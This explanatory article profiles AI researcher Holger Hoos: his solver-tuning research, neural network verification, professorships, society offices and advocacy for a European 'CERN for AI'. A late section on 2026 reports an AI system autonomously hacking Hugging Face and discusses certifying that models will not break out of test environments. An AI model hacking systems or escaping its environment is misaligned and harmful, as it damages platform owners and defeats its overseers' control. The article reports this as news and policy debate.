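| EAX, round trips | 3.22 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 0.61 |
| CaDiCaL, circuit formulae | 1.44 | 1.36 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| probSAT, random formulae | 3.03 | 5.76 | 5.86 | 8.87 |
| CPLEX, Regions200 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.01 | did not finish |
| CPLEX, RCW2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.00 | did not finish |

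GPS had the best median on four of the six tasks after six hours and on four after 24 hours. The figure of five tasks in the article's conclusion is correct only if a lead at either time counts as a win.

GPS also needed less checking afterwards. Using SMAC well means running it many times and then testing every result on the whole training set. After six hours of tuning CPLEX on Regions200, the testing took 140 hours for SMAC and 1.6 hours for GPS.

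On the same task, GPS's speed-up fell from 1.16 after six hours to 0.68 after 24. GPS picks the best value of each parameter separately, so it can return a combination it has never run. Pushak and Hoos suspected that interactions between parameters caused both this failure and the early stall on probSAT.

Some of their choices made the results look better. They picked four of the tasks because the earlier study had found sensitive parameters there. They also gave EAX worse default settings, since tuning could barely improve on the real ones, so its threefold speed-up is partly artificial. Many irace runs stopped well before their time limit, and 2.5% of SMAC's runs crashed. The experiment supports GPS as a quick way to tune solvers whose parameters are mostly independent. On their software page, Pushak and Hoos advise people to consider another method for other solvers.

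### The Humboldt Professorship

Researchers can't apply for an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship themselves. A German university has to nominate them through its rector or president, and a non-university research institute can take part only jointly with a university. Candidates may come from any discipline, but the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation requires them to work abroad and qualify for a full professorship in Germany. The university must provide the infrastructure for their research and explain how it will keep the researchers after the award ends, according to the information portal Research in Germany.

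The award funds the first years of the professorship. When Hoos received it, the usual amount was 3.5 million euros, or 5 million in experimental fields, over five years. The maximum is now 10 million over seven years, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Humboldt Professorship*.

RWTH Aachen University nominated Hoos, and the foundation selected him in November 2021 for an award of 5 million euros. His funding began on 1 January 2022. He holds one of the professorships reserved for AI, which are part of the federal government's AI strategy, as JARA's *Summit Meeting of Alexander von Humboldt Professors* explains. JARA is a research alliance between RWTH Aachen and Forschungszentrum Jülich, a nearby national research centre.

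The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation based its case for Hoos on automated machine learning (AutoML). It argued that there are too few experts to build all the AI systems that people could use, so the benefits might go to only a few people, or monopolies might form. AutoML requires less time, staff and specialist knowledge, so more people could build these systems. The foundation called Hoos a pioneer of the field and wrote that companies such as IBM and Amazon use his work commercially, though it named no products. It also expected him to help set up a research alliance between Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, and to work with Jülich to apply his methods in science and industry.

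AutoML lowers the skill needed to choose and tune a model. The foundation's hope of preventing monopolies is harder to support, because a company can also dominate through its data and computing power, which automated tuning does not redistribute.

### The chair and the AI Center in Aachen

Hoos used the award and additional money from the university to set up the Chair for AI Methodology (AIM). It began with Hoos, one assistant professor, an administrator and a system administrator, according to RWTH Aachen University's *AIM News*. Marie Anastacio, who had worked on algorithm configuration with Hoos in Leiden, joined as a postdoc that July, and three doctoral students arrived in April 2023.

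RWTH Aachen University's *People* now lists two assistant professors, two postdocs and nine doctoral students. Their subjects include reinforcement learning, time series and music analysis, and one researcher works with the railway company Deutsche Bahn on monitoring tracks and other equipment. The chair is part of the ADA group, which now spans Aachen, Leiden and UBC. Group members develop Sparkle, a software platform meant to make algorithm selection and configuration easier to use.

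The RWTH AI Center is a much larger network across the university. It has almost 100 members from 76 institutes, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package* of September 2025. It covers AI methods, their use in fields such as engineering and the life sciences, and their effects on society. Hoos is one of six researchers who lead it, though some profiles describe him as its head. In *General information*, he describes himself as co-chair of its board of directors.

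The center also takes part in the economic conversion of the nearby Rhineland coal-mining region, according to its February newsletter (RWTH Aachen University, 2026). The state government's slogan for this is "from coal to AI", and it relies heavily on the supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich and an "AI factory" under construction around it. According to *Prof. Dr. Holger Hoos*, by the conference organiser Rise of AI, Hoos played a significant part in setting up the factory.

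### Verifying neural networks

Much of the group's recent work applies algorithm selection and configuration to a safety problem. A neural network that classifies an image correctly may get it wrong after a change too small for a person to notice. Testing many altered images can reveal such an error but can't prove that none exists. Verification aims at a proof. For an input x and a maximum change ε, it has to show that

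f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each component i

where f is the label that the network assigns.

This is easy for a simple classifier. Suppose it computes 2u − v from two inputs and answers "yes" if the result is positive. For u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the result is 0.8. The worst change lowers u by ε and raises v by ε, which gives 0.8 − 3ε, so the answer stays "yes" as long as ε is below about 0.267. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either active or switched off, and a small change in the input can flip many of them, so a verifier may have to work through a huge number of combinations, much like a systematic SAT solver.

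One approach translates the question into a mixed integer program and gives it to a solver such as CPLEX. Someone then has to choose the solver and its settings, which are problems Hoos had worked on at UBC. With Matthias König and Jan van Rijn in Leiden, he published an article in 2022 on speeding up verification with algorithm configuration and a portfolio of solvers (listed in Universiteit Leiden's *Holger Hoos*). König completed a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, in 2025. In Aachen, Konstantin Kaulen developed methods that predict how long different verifiers will take and choose between them, as SATzilla does for SAT solvers.

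The group also studies robustness distributions, which record how large a change a network tolerates on each of many inputs. As with run times, the group looks at the whole distribution because a network with a good average may still be fragile on some inputs. Computing these distributions takes a lot of computing power for large networks. A master's project shared between Aachen and Leiden is meant to reduce this by using classifiers that apply random changes to their input.

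Work on configuration also continues. LIACS's list of theses Hoos has supervised, *Hoos, prof.dr. H.H*, includes Anastacio's 2026 doctoral thesis on how configurators should sample new settings.

### Present posts

Hoos holds three university posts. His main one is at RWTH Aachen University, where his chair's website, which mentions events of May 2026, still lists him as its professor. He is also Professor of Machine Learning at Leiden, a part-time post according to Rise of AI, and an adjunct professor at UBC. The latest dated source confirming these two posts is the Aachen information package of September 2025.

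## Editorial work, society offices, fellowships and public positions

Hoos has both honours and offices, which short biographies of him tend not to distinguish. A fellowship rewards past work and brings no duties. The president of a scientific association is elected for a limited term. A journal appoints its editor-in-chief, who is responsible for what it publishes.

### Three fellowships

Hoos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2015, while he was a professor at UBC. AAAI reserves the title for people who have contributed to the field for a long time, usually at least ten years. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of national AI societies, made him a fellow in 2020.

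The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named Hoos a Fellow for his contributions to automated algorithm selection and configuration in optimisation and machine learning, according to Leiden University's *Holger Hoos appointed ACM Fellow*. The university dates the announcement to 13 January 2020, but the year must be 2021, because Hoos mentions the COVID-19 pandemic in the article.

ACM named 95 fellows in that round and intends the title for the top 1% of its members. According to Leiden University, only two people in the Netherlands had received it before, Andy Tanenbaum and Martin Kersten, both retired. Hoos, who won the Humboldt Professorship ten months later, said at the time that the fellowship was probably the biggest award he would ever get.

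### Offices in journals and associations

Hoos, in *Outreach & service*, gives the starting dates of most of his offices:

| Organisation | Office | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association | President | 2009–2013 |
| CLAIRE, now CAIRNE | Chair of the board | From February 2020 |
| EurAI | Vice-president, then president | From September 2020, president from 2024 |
| *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) | Editor-in-chief | From January 2021, since ended |
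| AAAI | Member of the President's Advisory Committee | From February 2021 |

JAIR has been free to read online since 1993 and published both the SATzilla and ParamILS articles. Hoos held other roles at the journal before he became its editor-in-chief. He describes himself as a former editor-in-chief and a member of its advisory board in a biography with a 2024 copyright notice, so his term probably ended in that year or earlier.

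Hoos was elected to EurAI's board in September 2020, with Carles Sierra as president, according to EurAI's *Board Composition*. He succeeded Sierra as president in 2024. In December 2025, EurAI listed Hoos as president and Marija Slavkovik as vice-president. RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package* of September 2025 still lists him as vice-president, which is out of date.

Hoos may no longer be president of EurAI. EurAI elects its board members for two years, and they can stand for re-election twice. Three terms counted from September 2020 end in 2026, so he was due to leave the board that year unless EurAI made an exception or counts time as president separately.

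Hoos became a trustee of AIhub, a non-profit that publishes information about AI for a general audience, in 2020. In 2021 he was a senior expert for the European Commission on promoting human-centred AI abroad, and he sat on international advisory boards for Germany's AI excellence centres, the Flemish AI Research Programme and Sorbonne University's AI centre. In June 2023 he received a silver medal for helping to establish the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics.

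### CLAIRE, now CAIRNE

Hoos launched CLAIRE in 2018 with Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It began as an appeal for stronger European AI research, and more than 550 AI experts signed its founding document. The founders then turned it into a non-profit association under Belgian law, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe. After about five years, the association changed its short name to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", because of a legal challenge over the trademark "CLAIRE". Hoos was still chair of the board in September 2025.

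CAIRNE represents its members in Brussels and national capitals, organises events, and helps laboratories find partners for EU-funded projects. It submitted comments on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and on the 2021 proposal that became the EU's AI Act. Its members took leading roles in four networks of AI research centres that the EU set up in 2020. Hoos led VISION, the project that coordinated these networks.

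Hoos has called CAIRNE's research network the largest in the world for AI. It has more than 500 member groups and institutes, with over 17,000 employees in 41 countries. The employee figure covers the members' whole staff, so it doesn't measure how many people are active in the association. Similarly, more than 1,100 supporters from industry had signed up by 2022, but the association's network for companies had only 12 members.

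In September 2021, CLAIRE shared the German AI Innovation Prize, worth 100,000 euros, with the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). ELLIS is a network focused on machine learning, while CLAIRE covers all areas of AI. Hoos, as chair, accepted the award on CLAIRE's behalf.

### The case for a CERN for AI

CLAIRE originally planned to link existing laboratories across Europe in a network of centres of excellence and to create a central facility with equipment that none of them could afford. The model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states share the cost of its accelerators, and most of the scientists who use them work for universities elsewhere.

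Hoos has also argued for the facility under his own name. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview with him in October 2023 under the title "We need a CERN for AI", and RWTH Aachen University published another on the subject in February 2024. On this question, his position and the association's are the same. The case rests on three premises:

1. Europe depends on a few foreign companies for its most capable AI systems.
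2. Research on such systems needs more computing power than a single university can buy.
3. The public should have some control over how these systems develop and who benefits from them.

If all three hold, European countries have a reason to build a large facility together and keep it in public hands.

A public facility would remove only part of the dependence on foreign companies. In the February 2024 interview, Hoos also discussed Microsoft's investment in Germany, which included data centres in the Rhineland. Such centres add computing power there, but Microsoft decides what they run and who may use them. A European facility could train its own models without renting computers from an American company. It would probably still need American chips, as the publicly funded supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich does.

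JUPITER, which has roughly 24,000 Nvidia AI chips, also illustrates why size matters. If CAIRNE's 500 member groups shared it equally, each would have 48 chips all year, or the whole machine for 17.5 hours a year. That is enough for many experiments, but a single training run using the whole machine for 30 days would take the yearly shares of 41 groups. A central facility therefore makes possible work that equal shares would rule out, but somebody has to decide which few projects get the time.

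The premise about public control rests partly on values. Hoos uses the phrase "AI for All" for AI that brings benefits to everyone in society "rather than profits to a select few". Unlike a company, which has to earn money from its models, a public laboratory can work on problems with no prospect of profit. Even under public ownership, the member countries would have to agree on whether companies may use the facility and whether it should publish its models.

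Researchers have disagreed about the plan for years, and *Times Higher Education* reported in February 2020 that scientists were split over a "Cern of AI". One objection is that a central laboratory could draw money and talented people away from good groups elsewhere. ELLIS instead set up its units at existing institutions. CLAIRE's plan partly meets the objection because it keeps the network of centres and would let visiting researchers use the facility without giving up their jobs at home. The network and the facility would still compete for the same public money.

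The comparison with CERN also makes the costs look more predictable than they are. CERN's largest accelerator runs in a tunnel finished in the 1980s, but AI chips fall behind within a few years, so the member countries would have to keep replacing the most expensive equipment. They would also compete with companies that can raise money faster, a problem CERN doesn't have.

### A pause in 2023

Hoos usually discusses the risks of AI as a researcher, not on behalf of CAIRNE. He was a panelist at two Science Media Center Germany press briefings on whether AI was approaching general or superhuman intelligence, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) and *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). Both transcripts identify him by his Aachen professorship.

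In spring 2023 Hoos signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, but they didn't pause. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos said researchers should use such a pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation was needed.

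Calling for both a pause and more investment in the same interview is consistent if the money pays for research on existing systems, because the pause proposed in the letter covered only the training of more powerful ones. Studying a model's weaknesses also takes computing power and trained people. The two calls would conflict if a CERN for AI tried to match the leading companies, because it would then have to train the kind of system that such a pause is meant to stop.

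Hoos raised the same concern in June 2024, when the German online magazine *Telepolis* ran an article with him on the use of AI to manipulate elections. According to its headline, people had released AI systems before anyone understood the risks well.

### Slower development and misuse in 2026

The question of a slowdown came up again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a blog post for slower and better controlled development. One of his reasons was an attack a few weeks earlier in which an AI system had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Science Media Center Germany, which provides journalists with expert comments, asked nine researchers, including Hoos, for their views. It published the replies in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research needed?") (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026).

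Amodei had proposed three steps:

1. Outside teams would get largely unrestricted access to the ways in which the leading US companies develop, test and monitor their models.
2. Democratic countries would agree on common rules, at first voluntary and later binding. A model able to break out of its test environment, for example, would need a certificate that it was very unlikely to do so.
3. Countries would coordinate the pace of development worldwide. They might ban some uses, stop development if dangers appeared, and limit the use of AI to improve AI.

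He thought autocratic states might refuse to take part, and suggested export controls on AI chips to keep those states from gaining a monopoly. OpenAI and Google agreed with much of the proposal. The centre pointed out that AI companies also have selfish reasons to issue such warnings, because the warnings attract publicity and may protect the companies from blame after an accident.

According to the centre's summary, the researchers considered the proposals sensible but unfinished, and wanted them to build on existing regulation. They regarded the risks as real but almost impossible to quantify. The summary combines nine people's replies, so it may not reflect Hoos's own view on any given point.

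Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety in Stuttgart, agreed with the direction but doubted that the plan would work. Amodei wanted the United States to extend its lead over China, and Hagendorff argued that a national arms race fits badly with a coordinated slowdown. He also said that too few people could inspect the models independently, and that Germany had no professorship devoted to AI safety in the narrow sense.

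The certificate in Amodei's second step would also require much stronger evidence than current verification methods provide. Hoos's group works on proving robustness to small changes, which is a precise property of one network and one input. Whether a model will try to escape from a test environment depends on its behaviour over long tasks in situations nobody has listed in advance, and there is no comparable formula for this.

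Ten days after the centre published the replies, Hoos appeared on the midday programme of ZDF, a German public broadcaster. According to ZDF's *Der gefährliche Missbrauch von KI* (2026), he expected more and more people to misuse AI systems and therefore wanted AI companies to bear more responsibility. ZDF's summary gives no details of what this responsibility should involve.

The argument for making companies responsible for misuse is strongest when they run a model on their own computers, because they can see how customers use it and block those who abuse it. The people behind an attack may also be impossible to find. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download loses that control. Strict liability for later misuse would therefore discourage open publication, which many university researchers rely on because it lets them examine a model directly. A publicly funded European laboratory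 would also have to choose whether to publish openly whenever it finished a powerful model.
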